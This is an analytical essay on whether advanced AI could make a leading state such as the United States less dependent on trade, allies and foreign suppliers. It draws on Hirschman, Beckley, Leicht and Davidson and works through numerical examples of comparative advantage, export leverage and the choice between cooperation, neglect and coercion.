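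Supply cutoffs also work differently for AI than for oil. A country that loses its oil imports can draw on its reserves until they run out. A company that uses a model over the internet can lose access the same day. But if the company has downloaded the model, nobody can take it back, and the company can keep using it for years as long as it has chips and electricity.

An older model may not be good enough, though. Leicht points out in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that in cyberattack and defense or financial trading, a model's usefulness depends on what the other side is using. A hospital can summarize patients' notes well with last year's model, but a bank defending its network always has to consider whether its tools are as new as its attackers'.

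Leicht also expects followers to fall further behind, because training advanced models keeps getting more expensive and Chinese companies seem to be giving up on open release. Xiaomi's decision to publish its model's weights is evidence against the claim about open release. The claim about training costs is more plausible, but a gap in test scores doesn't show how much buyers would lose by using the weaker model, and for most office work they may lose little.

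### Imported chips and minerals

A state with oil under its own soil may need foreign engineers and equipment, but no other government can withhold the oil. American AI companies depend on other countries for more basic inputs. Factories in Taiwan make most of their advanced chips, using machines from the Netherlands, and China dominates the processing of the rare earths used in motors, magnets and much electronic equipment.

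*The twilight of tech unilateralism*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell in Programmable Mutter, describes how the US and China each had leverage over the other in 2025, the US through its control of chip designs and China through rare earths. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that June that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths and that American industry depended heavily on potential adversaries. By then the administration was already softening its threats so that China wouldn't cripple parts of the US economy.

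American officials have recognized that they need partners. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, who said when he presented the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025 that the century "runs on compute and the minerals that feed it". The declaration is meant to bring friendly countries together to supply everything from minerals and energy to manufacturing and models. A hegemon that sells AI and has such a supply chain needs other countries' money and materials, so it has two reasons to stay on good terms with them.

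However, the expectation of self-sufficiency may already have influenced policy. Farrell draws on Graham Webster's interviews with former members of the Biden administration. They knew that restricting chip sales to China would cost American exporters money and damage relations, but some believed that AI would soon bring a lasting military and economic lead. Farrell infers that they thought the lost leverage over China would hardly matter if the United States got to self-improving AI first. He was skeptical of the bet. But if he has read their thinking correctly, it fits Copeland's prediction that a government will discount relationships it expects to need less.

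### Whether AI would crowd out other exports

AI exports could cause Dutch disease as oil exports do, by raising the exchange rate until the country's other goods cost too much abroad. Data centers also compete with other industries for electricity, electricians and capital.

Yet AI can also make the export industries hurt by a stronger dollar more productive. Suppose an American pump costs $1,000 to make and a dollar buys 0.90 euros, so a German customer pays €900. If AI exports push the dollar up by a fifth, the price rises to €1,080 and the customer buys from a competitor. If AI also cuts the cost of making the pump by a fifth, to $800, the price is €864, and the manufacturer sells more than before. Exporting crude oil doesn't make a domestic pump factory more productive in this way.

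Industries that automate slowly would suffer most. In Bastani and colleagues' model, automation raises wages throughout the economy, so services that still rely on people become relatively more expensive, even if they automate as fast as the private sector. These higher costs would therefore affect hospitals and schools, which export little, while manufacturers could escape them. Leicht expects cheaper goods from companies that use AI to put pressure on exporting manufacturers in every country, so AI may crowd out other nations' exports more than the hegemon's.

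The hegemon's other exports would affect how it behaved toward trade rules. Ross and Voeten linked growth in non-fuel exports to more cooperation. An AI-selling hegemon that also exported cars, aircraft and pumps would still have manufacturers who wanted other countries to lower their tariffs and keep them low. But those countries might have fewer exports of their own for which they wanted concessions in return, so a bargain would be harder to reach.

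### How a supplier turns dependence into influence

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the classic account of influence through trade. Trade directly strengthens a state by supplying goods it needs, including goods for war. Hirschman called this the supply effect. Trade also gives the state power over partners who would suffer if the trade stopped, which he called the influence effect. The state can have this influence without stopping the trade, or even threatening to, because its partners know that it could.

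The influence effect depends on what the partner gains from the trade and how hard that trade would be to replace. Suppose a country pays 60 a year for American AI services worth 100 to it, a gain of 40. If it has no alternative, it might make concessions worth up to 40 a year to keep them. If a Chinese company offers a service worth 90 at the same price, switching would reduce the country's gain by only 10 a year. Retraining staff and rebuilding software might also cost a one-time 50, which could deter a government that thinks only about the next election.

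Businesses that depend on the trade add to the supplier's influence, because they press their own government to stay on good terms with the supplier. A software company in Lisbon that has built its products on an American model would have reason to oppose any policy that put its access at risk.

Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with southeastern Europe. Germany bought farm goods from poorer countries, often at above world market prices, and paid in ways that obliged them to buy German goods in return. By 1938, more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade was with Germany, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. Replacing that trade would have caused Bulgaria great hardship, while losing it would have had little effect on Germany.

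The German method shows that a supplier may give up profit to gain influence. If the American company in the example above raised its price from 60 to 85, it would earn more, but the country's gain would fall from 40 to 15. The country would then have less to lose from a cutoff and more reason to try the Chinese service. A hegemon that wanted obedience more than money might therefore sell its AI cheaply, as Venezuela did with oil under Petrocaribe, instead of charging as much as it could.

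In 1978 Hirschman revisited his theory and thought it had made dependence look too permanent. A small country that depends on a large one thinks about the relationship constantly, while the large country has many other concerns. The small country may therefore work harder to escape than the large one does to keep it dependent.

### The 2026 limits on foreign access

Foreign customers experienced this dependence directly in 2026. In April, Anthropic released its Mythos model to a limited group through Project Glasswing. According to Leicht, the group initially included no company or government outside the United States. When Anthropic told the US government that it planned to widen access, the government intervened, citing security and limited computing capacity. By late May, a handful of American companies had a two-month head start with the most capable model available.

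A later executive order gives the US government, by Leicht's account, exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before public release. The Trump administration then used its export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic over cybersecurity, effectively cutting off access to Claude Fable 5 worldwide. Anthropic went on to release an upgraded version, Fable 5.1, on September 1, according to 9to5Mac.

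The security motive is credible in the case of Mythos. The concern was that the model could help people break into computer systems, and the restrictions kept it from nearly all Americans as well as foreigners. Those who had it reportedly used it mostly to defend against attacks, though Leicht mentions early media reports that the National Security Agency may have used it to carry out attacks. Governments have long restricted the sale of weapons for similar reasons.

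The concern about computing capacity is closer to economic self-interest. If there isn't enough for everyone, giving Americans priority resembles banning grain exports during a bad harvest. Leicht lists limited capacity among the incentives to favor domestic and trusted customers, along with the risk of misuse and the risk that rivals will copy a model by training their own on its answers. A government could cite security while also wanting the commercial advantage, and the outcome would look the same from abroad whatever the motive.

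Security and economic favoritism are not typical motives for a rentier to restrict sales. Kuwait wants to sell its oil to whoever will pay, and an exporter that restricts supply usually does so to raise the price. In 2026 the US government held back sales that an American company wanted to make, with no sign that it was trying to increase the company's profits. The government does not live on AI income, and it acted for security reasons, perhaps with some economic favoritism.

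The supply of American AI could be less dependable for other nations than the supply of oil, because the US government has little revenue at stake. Chávez probably needed oil money too badly to cut off his American customers. If Washington cut off foreign customers who pay American AI companies $10 billion a year, the treasury would lose about $0.6 billion, assuming a 30 percent profit margin and a 21 percent tax rate. A government that owned the companies would lose the whole $3 billion in profit. The companies can lobby against a cutoff, as Anthropic had reason to do, but the government has little financial reason to listen when it collects so little of the revenue.

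In the Fable 5 episode, foreign customers lost access because of a dispute between the US government and an American company, not because of any quarrel with them. Hirschman's theory mostly concerns a state that uses trade to get something from its partners, but a partner can suffer from its dependence even when the state wants nothing from it.

### Sovereign AI and sovereign oil

Many governments have responded to this dependence by seeking "sovereign AI", which can mean anything from a national language model to a data center on their own territory. American companies sell it to them. Yew and colleagues compare these sales with the concessions that Western oil companies obtained in the Middle East in the early and middle twentieth century. A concession gave a company exclusive rights to land that might contain oil, and the host state gave up much of its control over what happened there.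 They worry that a government that buys a "sovereign" system may likewise give a foreign company control over something the government considers its own.

The term covers several aims. A government may want to keep its citizens' data inside its borders, to prevent foreigners from shaping what its people read, or to be taken seriously in international negotiations. South Korean developers had a cultural reason, after OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands, which South Korea controls, as disputed with Japan. Singapore developed SEA-LION, a model that has outperformed leading commercial models in Indonesian languages. A data center full of American chips might keep data at home without serving the other aims.

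Yew and colleagues acknowledge that oil companies came to get a resource the host country already had, whereas AI companies claim to be bringing one. They argue that AI companies may still use that offer to disguise taking something valuable, such as data. That may be so, but the host country has less bargaining power than the oil states had.

Nationalization in the 1970s gave oil producers the rents because the reserves stayed in the ground and foreigners still wanted to buy the oil. A country that buys AI could not gain the rents by seizing a foreign-built data center, because they would remain with whoever develops the next model and designs the next chip. The government would get a building and chips that lose value every year. If the model ran there under license, the developer could stop updating it, and the government would have few foreign customers for what was left.

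Leicht thinks that trying to replace American AI would leave middle powers (states with substantial economies or armies but no frontier developer of their own) worse off. He says rules requiring public bodies to buy domestic models are spreading in Europe and East Asia. Such rules would give local companies inferior tools. Those companies would need protection from foreign competitors with better tools, and the protection would have to spread to more and more of the economy. Taiwan and South Korea protected young industries successfully while their economies were growing faster than the rest of the world, but today's aging middle powers don't have that growth.

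His argument depends on a large and growing gap between the best models and the rest. He also argues against replacing American AI, but preparing to lose it for a while is less expensive. A country could use the best American models for everyday work and keep enough chips at home to run an open-weight model in its hospitals, power grid and tax office if Washington cut it off. The backup would be worse, but the country would have to concede less to keep its access.

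## How AI could reduce a leading state's need for trade, allies and foreign labor

A hegemon would become self-sufficient only once its AI and machines could do nearly everything that other nations now do for it. Some of this is much easier to replace than the rest. A data center in Virginia might take over the work of a call center in Manila, but it can't replace a copper mine or a naval base.

In *Rogue Superpower*, the political scientist Michael Beckley (2020) argued that automation and aging populations would strengthen the United States while making it less willing to lead other countries. He renewed the argument in *The Age of American Unilateralism* (2025), early in Donald Trump's second term. The United States he describes already needed little from abroad. He puts its exports at 11 percent of GDP, against a world average of 30 percent, and a third of them go to Canada and Mexico.

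Beckley's precedent is the United States before 1945. By the 1880s it was the world's richest country, with the largest consumer market, vast resources and no major threats. It had some of the highest tariffs in the world, shunned international institutions and had formed only one alliance, with France during the Revolutionary War. By his figures, Soviet forces in the early Cold War were twice as strong as those of continental Western Europe, and communist countries held about a third of the world's industrial resources. Washington now needed allies to contain this threat, and it gained them by offering military protection and access to its markets.

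Beckley expects demography to bring back something like the earlier situation. According to projections in *Rogue Superpower*, over fifty years the number of adults aged 20 to 49 will fall by 36 percent in China, 42 percent in Japan and 17 percent in Germany, but rise by 10 percent in the United States. However, Americans have had too few children to replace themselves for most of the past half century. The projected growth therefore depends on immigrants, so it is a poor example of a country needing foreigners less.

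### Foreign workers and imported goods

Offshored services are probably the first dependency that AI could remove, because many of them involve no physical work. To replace a foreign call center, for example, AI has to understand callers, look up their accounts and settle their complaints. Beckley wrote in 2020 that call centers were moving back to the United States, and in 2025 that AI was replacing foreign ones. He gives no figures for either claim. The claims also differ, since a call center that moves home still has to hire people.

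Immigrants who pick fruit, lay bricks or bathe the elderly are harder to replace with machines. A robot would have to work safely in an orchard or a bathroom and cost less than the worker's wages. Beckley estimates that machines could take over nearly half of today's jobs by the 2030s, but this forecast doesn't show that such robots exist.

AI's effect on the need for imported goods depends mainly on whether robots can cancel out the advantage of low foreign wages. Suppose the materials for a lamp cost $8 anywhere. A foreign factory adds $2 of labor and $1 of shipping, for a total of $11, while an American factory adds $10 of labor, for a total of $18. If robots cut that $10 to less than $3, the lamp is cheaper to make at home. The foreign factory can buy the same robots, but they would save it at most the $2 per lamp it spends on labor.

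Beckley says American companies are returning to the United States for reasons like these, helped by cheap energy and 3D printing. But by his figures, American industrial output outside semiconductors fell by nearly 10 percent between 2000 and 2020, and one in three factory jobs disappeared. Automation can explain the lost jobs, but output should have risen if automation had been bringing production home on a large scale. Automation may have improved enough since then to reverse the trend, though he offers no measurements.

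Countries also import for reasons other than cheap labor. Beckley acknowledges that the United States gets base chemicals, generic drugs, rare earths and simple chips from China. AI might help chemists design a magnet that needs no rare earths, but a company would still have to build the plant, get permits and find the other ingredients. Beckley expects American reliance on the world economy to become narrower and easier to cut off, but not to disappear.

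### Export markets and foreign capital

A country exports mainly to pay for imports, so its need for foreign customers should shrink as it makes more at home. The exception is products that are expensive to develop and cheap to copy. If an AI model costs $10 billion to train, 100 million American customers would each have to pay $100 to cover the cost. Adding 300 million foreign customers would reduce that to $25. If training costs keep rising, as Leicht expects, American developers will have more reason to want foreign customers, at least while those costs are large relative to the home market.

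AI can't replace foreign capital directly. It would have to make Americans rich enough to pay for their own investments. In national accounts,

Capital from abroad = investment at home − saving at home

Suppose Americans invest 22 percent of national income and save 18 percent, so foreigners supply the remaining 4 percent. If a boom in data centers raises investment to 26 percent before it raises saving, the country needs twice as much foreign money. If AI profits later raised saving to 30 percent, the country would need none and could lend abroad.

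Beckley treats finance as a source of American power, because half of world trade and nearly 90 percent of international financial transactions take place in dollars. Washington can cut a country off from much of this system. But Americans can borrow cheaply from foreigners only as long as foreigners trust the dollar and want to hold it. In finance, then, AI has so far increased the United States' need for other countries. Leicht points out that AI developers are also running short of American sites where they can get power and permission to build data centers.

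### Allied forces and bases

Allies give the United States runways, ports, intelligence and soldiers close to its rivals. To do without allies, it would need weapons that could find and hit distant targets, and keep themselves supplied, for long enough to stop an invasion.

Beckley thinks drones, submarines, long-range bombers, cyberweapons and precision missiles make this increasingly possible. He calculated in 2020 that the price of one aircraft carrier would buy 6,500 stealth drones or 8,500 loitering cruise missiles, which circle an area until they find a target. To win a war over Taiwan, China would have to seize and hold the island, while the United States would only have to prevent that. Swarms of cheap weapons are better suited to stopping an invasion than to carrying one out.

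But his plan was to place these weapons in advance in likely conflict zones, most of which are in other countries' territory. A missile launcher near the Chinese coast would need Japan, the Philippines or Taiwan to host it, just as a barracks would, so drones would reduce the number of Americans at overseas bases more than the need for the bases.

Beckley's account also suggests that the United States still needs allies to fight. He wrote in 2025 that American ammunition would run out within weeks of a major war, and he said on the podcast The Grand Strategy Sessions that the military is where he sees a lot of American decline. *A Free World That Works* (Beckley 2025) recommends a closer alliance in which Poland, South Korea, Taiwan and Ukraine hold the front line and other allies support them with longer-range weapons. He would also punish countries that deny the United States the use of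 bases, which implies that he thinks it still needs them.

Part of his military argument also changed between the two Foreign Affairs essays. In 2020 he expected Russia and China to spend less on weapons as they paid for more pensions, so the United States would have less need of allies. By 2025 both were arming quickly despite their aging populations, with Russia spending 8 percent of GDP on defense. He then argued that weak allies facing stronger enemies would make American commitments too risky. Both arguments lead to the United States going its own way, so that outcome is weak evidence for either one.

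### Specialized suppliers

A leading state may find it hardest to stop depending on foreign companies that make things nobody else can. These include Taiwan's chipmakers; ASML, the Dutch company that builds the only machines able to print the most advanced chips; and the South Korean companies that make much of the fast memory that AI chips need. To replace these suppliers, AI would have to rediscover what their engineers have learned over decades, much of which nobody has written down. Robots would then have to build the equipment and its thousands of precise parts.

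An American president could not end the country's dependence on foreign suppliers by seizing a factory, because the machines need constant servicing by their makers and engineers are hard to coerce. These suppliers therefore have leverage that a mine owner may lack.

Forethought, a research organization, suggests that allies could threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, though it admits this is far outside what governments now consider. In an article that Farrell introduced in Programmable Mutter, he and Abe Newman argue more generally that the United States must adjust to no longer being the only country with such chokepoints.

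### Other explanations for American conduct

Trump's treatment of other countries looks much as Beckley predicted. In his first term he considered charging allies the cost of hosting American troops plus 50 percent. At the start of his second term he threatened Denmark over Greenland, talked of taking back the Panama Canal, and used tariff threats to get immigration concessions from Canada, Colombia and Mexico (Keohane and Nye, *The End of the Long American Century*, 2025).

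Several explanations have nothing to do with AI. Beckley offers some of them alongside aging and automation. He argues that the American-led order outlived its original purpose once the Soviet Union collapsed. He adds that allies cut their own defense spending, that international institutions became gridlocked, and that some American regions lost their factories because of trade. He calls Trump "more accelerant than architect". Critics who give Trump a larger role point to his habit of treating every relationship as a deal and his belief that nearly every country needs the American market. In April 2025 Trump compared the United States to a department store.

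Another account starts from American weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Between Two Orders* projects that Western democracies will produce less than 40 percent of world output by 2060, as power moves to Asia and the global South. A state in relative decline might also press its allies for money, but it would do so because it could no longer afford to support them.

The timing favors explanations that include domestic politics. Populations age and factories automate slowly, yet American policy changed sharply with elections. Joe Biden rejoined the Paris climate agreement and reversed the withdrawal from the World Health Organization in 2021, and Trump ordered the United States out of both again in 2025. Slow trends might explain why a president can treat allies roughly with few consequences, but not why one president did so and the next did not.

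Trump's tariffs also seem to reflect a fear of dependence. His administration wanted factories back because it thought the country relied too heavily on foreign ones, and Rubio said the same about rare earths. This fits Copeland's account of states that expect to lose their supplies better than it fits a hegemon that no longer needs any. Recent American conduct is therefore weak evidence that AI has already weakened the country's ties to others.

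### Whether overwhelming productivity ends the gains from trade

*AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order*, a forum post from January 1, 2026, draws the parallel between citizens and nations most directly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The post argues, much as Kulveit and colleagues do, that democracy rests on a state's need for its workers, and adds that international rules rest on countries' need to trade. If AGI gave one country an overwhelming lead in productivity, it would erode other countries' comparative advantages and so weaken the reasons for keeping to common rules. The leader could then move from a "maritime" strategy, which relies on trade, to a "continental" one, which relies on its own territory and resources.

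The post calls itself "fairly speculative", and its claim about comparative advantage needs correcting. A country has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than another country would, even if the other country is better at making everything. A simple example has two countries, a leader and a partner, that make only software and chairs.

Suppose the leading country and a partner country each have 100 workers. In a day, a worker in the leading country can make 12 units of software or 6 chairs, and a worker in the partner country can make 2 units of software or 4 chairs. The leader is better at both, but it gives up 2 units of software for every chair it makes, while the partner gives up only half a unit. The partner should therefore make chairs and the leader should make software. If people in both countries spend a quarter of their income on chairs,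 the price settles at 1 unit of software per chair, and the partner sells the leader 300 chairs for 300 units of software.

Now suppose AI makes the leader's workers 100 times as productive at both tasks. The leader still gives up 2 units of software for each chair it makes, so the partner keeps its comparative advantage in chairs. But the leader now wants 15,000 chairs, and the partner can make only 400. The leader has to make most of its own, so the amount of software a chair trades for rises to the 2 units the leader gives up to make one. The partner still sells 300 chairs, but now gets 600 units of software for them.

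| What people consume in a day | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, with trade | 900 software, 300 chairs | 90,000 software, 15,000 chairs |
| Leader, without trade | 900 software, 150 chairs | 90,000 software, 15,000 chairs |
| Partner, with trade | 300 software, 100 chairs | 600 software, 100 chairs |
| Partner, without trade | 150 software, 100 chairs | 150 software, 100 chairs |

AI has made trade more valuable to the partner and worthless to the leader. Before AI, if trade had ended, the leader would have lost half its chairs and the partner half its software. With AI, the leader would lose nothing and the partner would lose three quarters of its software. The forum post is therefore wrong that a large productivity lead must destroy comparative advantage, but its concern about incentives still holds, because the leader may offer excellent terms and still have no reason to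 mind if trade stops.

AI would eliminate comparative advantage only if it raised productivity unevenly, by just enough to make relative productivity the same in both countries. Suppose a chair takes twice as much labor as a unit of software in the leading state, but half as much in its trading partner. If AI made the leader's workers 100 times as productive at software and 400 times as productive at chairs, a chair would take half as much labor as a unit of software in both countries, and neither would gain by trading. If the leader's productivity at chairs rose even more, the partner would gain by making software and importing chairs.

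The example also leaves out anything the leader can't make at home. If it needs copper from the partner, becoming 100 times richer will make it want far more copper, and the price could rise steeply. AI would then increase its dependence. How much a very productive state needs other nations depends on how many of the goods it wants can be made at home, like chairs, and how many must be imported, like copper.

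### When AI replaces what poorer countries sell

In the example, the partner's terms improve because AI leaves the relative cost of chairs unchanged. Korinek and Stiglitz study a worse case for poor countries in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), where machines take over the particular work these countries sell.

In their model, a developing country exports goods made with unskilled labor. Rich countries combine that labor (L) with capital (K), which includes the skills of educated workers:

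World output = K^α × L^(1−α)

In competitive markets, owners of capital receive a share α of output and unskilled workers receive the rest. Labor-saving AI raises α. This increases total output if capital is plentiful enough for companies to adopt the technology, but it also reduces workers' share. Workers lose overall unless capital per worker is very high, above e^(1/(1−α)) in the model's units.

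Suppose the world has two units of capital per unit of labor and AI raises α, capital's share of income, from 0.4 to 0.5. Output per unit of labor rises from 1.32 to 1.41, or about 7 percent. Labor's share falls from 60 to 50 percent, so its income falls from 0.79 to 0.71, or nearly 11 percent. A country that sells only unskilled labor becomes poorer by the same nearly 11 percent. If its people were already close to subsistence, the loss could push them below it.

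When the same thing happens within a country, the government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this on a large scale between countries, and that governments mainly care about their own citizens.

Workers may do better in the long run. Higher profits lead companies to build more machines, and if nothing else is scarce, this eventually raises wages above their old level. But if production also needs scarce land or minerals, the owners of those resources may take the gains, and workers can stay worse off permanently. Mineral exporters could therefore benefit from the same automation that hurts clothing exporters, though they could lose out if AI lets manufacturers use fewer raw materials. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that oil exporters may fare very differently from exporters of rare earths.

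They stress that experts disagree widely about how much AI will change the economy. They think China has developed far enough to be among the winners. They analyze income and make no claim about how powerful states would treat the losers. But a country has less leverage over rich countries if they no longer need its workers.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A leading state might also need others less if its economy grew to make up most of the world economy. Tom Davidson, who studies how advanced AI could change growth and power, argued in 2025 that a state could grow this dominant without any aggression.

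Economies have lately grown roughly exponentially, so two that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks growth could become faster than exponential, because a country could use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output, and so on. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew.

Under these conditions a modest lead can become enormous. Suppose two economies follow the same growth path, but one is 50 percent larger. At today's growth of about 3 percent a year, the larger one is 14 years ahead. If growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the follower's.

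The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson therefore puts the threshold at half of world output, above which a country could refuse to trade and still outgrow the rest of the world, or trade only on terms that preserved its lead.

He cites Britain as evidence that the United States might pass that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. The American economy is now one third as large as the rest of the world's combined. If it grew eightfold relative to the rest, the ratio would be 8 to 3, and the United States would produce a little over 70 percent of world output.

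Britain's precedent shows that a country's share of the world economy can rise a great deal, but Britain started at 1 percent, and a country starting at 25 percent could not repeat its eightfold rise. Britain's rise also took four centuries. More importantly, it left Britain dependent on imported food and cotton, and on foreign customers for its cloth. A country can grow much faster than others by specializing and trading with them, and its size is then little evidence that it could do without them.

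Davidson considers the objection that no country can make every essential product. He imagines that if trade stopped suddenly, output everywhere might fall to a third of its former level, but a country with more than half of world output would keep its lead. If its economy then doubled every year, it would recover in less than two years. It could also avoid any fall in output by withdrawing from trade gradually.

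This answer assumes that every country loses the same share of its output. Suppose the leader produces 60 and the rest of the world 40. If both lose two thirds, the leader still has 60 percent of world output. But if the leader lost two thirds because it could no longer get chipmaking equipment, while the others lost only a third, it would produce 20 and they would produce almost 27. The country that relied most on AI could easily suffer most from a shortage of chips.

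Davidson finds another objection more convincing. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales abroad. Davidson doubts that the government is united enough to do so, and thinks many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies and themselves. He considers such restrictions more likely if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies together tried to outgrow authoritarian rivals.

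However, copying might not keep up with invention. If AI sped up research a hundredfold in one country, engineers elsewhere with weaker AI could take months to work out how a new machine worked, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson accepts that such a lead might be decisive, but notes that other countries could use American AI to do the copying if several companies were competing to sell it.

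### Most of the factories are abroad

Davidson also explains why the United States might have more reason to trade after developing AGI. AI would supply abundant thinking, but it would still need other inputs, such as manual workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. He roughly estimates the world's physical capital at $400 trillion. If it is distributed in line with output, $300 trillion of it is in other countries, about twelve times what the United States produces in a year.

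Davidson expects an American company with highly capable AI to start earning money immediately by directing workers in existing German factories, rather than wait for new factories at home. German factories would then build the first advanced robots, those robots would build more in Germany, and the German government could tax the output. The United States might therefore lead the world in AI even if most of the new machines were in other countries.

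How the profits were divided would depend on competition between AI companies. If several American companies offered similar AI, the German factory owners could bargain and keep much of the gain. A single company could charge them nearly all that its AI was worth to them. Either way, the American government would have a reason to stay on good terms with Germany, because American companies would lose a great deal of revenue if the trade stopped.

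This dependence could end quickly or last for decades. Davidson has estimated that after AGI the stock of machines and factories might double in about a year. At that rate, an American stock worth $100 trillion would match today's foreign stock in about 19 months, though the foreign stock would be growing too. If robots build other robots much more slowly, foreign factories would remain valuable for decades.

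### Whether lost leverage could be recovered

Leicht argues that countries without frontier AI may permanently lose their influence. He assumes that AI will keep improving rapidly and that American developers will earn most of the profit. The gap between leaders and followers would then keep widening, because developers can use better models to build still better ones and the revenue pays for more computing power.

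He doesn't expect these countries to become poor. Their people might be healthier and richer than today and still be able to import some AI, though not the latest. But their exports would buy a shrinking share of what the world produces. If a middle power with an economy of 15 grows by 2 percent a year and a hegemon with an economy of 100 grows by 10 percent, after twenty years their economies will be 22 and 673. The middle power will be almost 50 percent richer, but its economy will have gone from 15 percent of the size of the hegemon's to about 3 percent.

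Americans who lose their jobs can vote for a government that taxes the AI companies. Leicht thinks foreigners are more exposed to what the United States decides because they can't vote there. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) also warn in *The AI Divide* that competition between the United States and China could leave most countries behind.

A country with a small share of world output can still have considerable leverage. Taiwan's economy is only about a thirtieth the size of America's, yet American AI companies would be in serious trouble without its chips. Leicht recognizes this. He told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that even if AI designed a cure for cancer, somebody would have to test it and build plants to make it. Europeans, South Koreans and Japanese are good at such work, which he thinks gives them something to offer the United States.

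These advantages could disappear if the United States built the same capacity at home. According to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of the interview, this is likely if foreign factories can't work closely with the best models. American investors might also buy the most useful factories before the host governments realize what the factories are worth. Those governments could still tax or regulate them, but less of the profit would stay in the country, and the owners could move production to the United States when robots made that cheaper.

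"Permanent" is probably too strong. Leicht himself observes that the great economic positions of the past, built on gold, spices or oil, did not last. An American lead in AI could also fade if progress slowed and others copied what was already known. Davidson expects other countries to catch up once the leader runs out of new technology to discover, unless it has used its head start to take control of resources they need, including those in space.

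## When a state that needs little from others would cooperate, ignore or coerce them

A country that has lost its leverage over a hegemon can't insist on good treatment. The hegemon might keep dealing fairly with the country, begin to ignore it, or start taking what it has.

*After Victory* (Ikenberry 2000) describes nearly the same choice for states that win major wars. The winner suddenly becomes much more powerful and can dominate the other states, abandon them, or build a lasting order that they accept. AI could bring a similar gain in power without a war.

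### A simple model of the choice

The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and does not come from the literature. A hegemon compares three policies toward another country and picks the one worth most to it:

Fair dealing = G − c

Coercion = T − k

Neglect = 0

G is what the hegemon gains from trade and cooperation, and c is what it concedes in return, such as lower tariffs or obedience to a court. T is what it could take by force or threats, and k is the burden of doing so, in weapons, soldiers, lost trade and retaliation. Under neglect, it makes no deals or threats, so its gains and losses are both zero.

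| Situation | G | c | T | k | Fair dealing | Coercion | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High need, costly coercion | 100 | 30 | 90 | 50 | 70 | 40 | Fair dealing |
| Need falls tenfold, coercion still costly | 10 | 30 | 9 | 50 | −20 | −41 | Neglect |
| High need, cheap coercion | 100 | 30 | 90 | 5 | 70 | 85 | Coercion |
| Need falls tenfold, cheap coercion | 10 | 30 | 9 | 5 | −20 | 4 | Coercion |

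When the hegemon needs less, it gains less from either robbing the other country or trading with it. A fall in need therefore leads to neglect unless coercion is also cheap. Even in the last row, coercion wins by only 4. If need fell twentyfold instead of tenfold, the takings would be worth 4.5 and cost 5 to collect, so the hegemon would leave the country alone even though it could easily overpower it.

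The two low-need rows assume that the hegemon would still have to concede 30. That is reasonable for some concessions, such as accepting a court's authority, which can limit the hegemon's freedom about as much whether trade is large or small. But a country with little leverage might settle for less. If it asked for only 3, fair dealing would be worth 7 to the hegemon, more than either neglect or easy coercion. Some trade would probably survive this way, on terms the hegemon largely chose and with few binding rules.

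Neglect can still do a lot of harm. In the earlier example of software and chairs, the poorer partner lost three quarters of its software when trade stopped. A neglected country would also lose any military protection it had been getting, which could matter more than the trade if it had a dangerous neighbor.

### Why a shrinking share proves little

Leicht expects middle powers to shrink relative to the hegemon even as they grow richer. That alone doesn't mean the hegemon will lose interest in them. Gains of 100 are 10 percent of an economy of 1,000 and only 0.1 percent of an economy of 100,000, but if the other three terms stay the same, fair dealing is still worth 70 and coercion 40, so the hegemon makes the same choice at either size.

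In the software example, the partner's small size mattered only because the partner couldn't supply enough chairs to affect what they cost the leader. A partner that sold something the leader couldn't produce at home would have stayed important no matter how small it became.

Size can also matter indirectly. A government has only so many diplomats and may drop the smallest negotiations first. Some concessions become larger as the hegemon grows, since opening a market a hundred times as large may upset more domestic producers. Anyone who predicts neglect from falling shares needs to show that some effect of this kind will occur.

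### Whether a rich hegemon would be generous

Suppose the hegemon's government no longer cares only about itself, and values treating the other country fairly as much as an income of 25. Fair dealing in the second row of the table then rises from −20 to 5 and beats neglect. It also wins in the third row, by 95 to 85, and beats coercion in the last row, by 5 to 4. A fairly modest regard for others can therefore lead the hegemon to cooperate even when it no longer needs the other country, though a small change in the numbers could reverse the result in the last row.

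Wealth might make regard for others more effective. A concession of 30 is 3 percent of an income of 1,000, which people would notice, but only 0.03 percent of an income of 100,000. If each extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer, the concession becomes a smaller sacrifice, while their wish to see others treated decently may not weaken.

By the same reasoning, however, what the hegemon gains by trade or force is also worth less to it. Greater wealth changes its choice only by giving more weight to non-monetary motives. These could be sympathy for foreigners or horror at killing them, but also a grudge or a desire to rule.

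Rich countries' record on foreign aid is not encouraging. OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts aid from the main group of donor countries at 0.26 percent of their combined national income, down from 0.34 percent a year earlier (OECD press release, 2026). Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7 percent.

Foreign aid doesn't reliably rise with income from year to year. In 2025 it fell by 23.1 percent after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, the largest drop on record, even though GDP grew by 1.7 percent. In 2020, when GDP shrank by 4.1 percent, aid rose by 4 percent. The United States accounted for three quarters of the 2025 decline. It cut its aid by 56.9 percent although it had not become poorer, so the reason must be mainly political.

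Oil money doesn't determine how a state treats other countries. Norway gave 1.03 percent of its income in aid, the largest share of any country in the group. Outside the group, the United Arab Emirates increased its aid by 55.5 percent and Qatar by 23.4 percent, while Kuwait reduced its aid by 20.3 percent. Rulers of oil states have differed as much at home, as Oman and Equatorial Guinea show.

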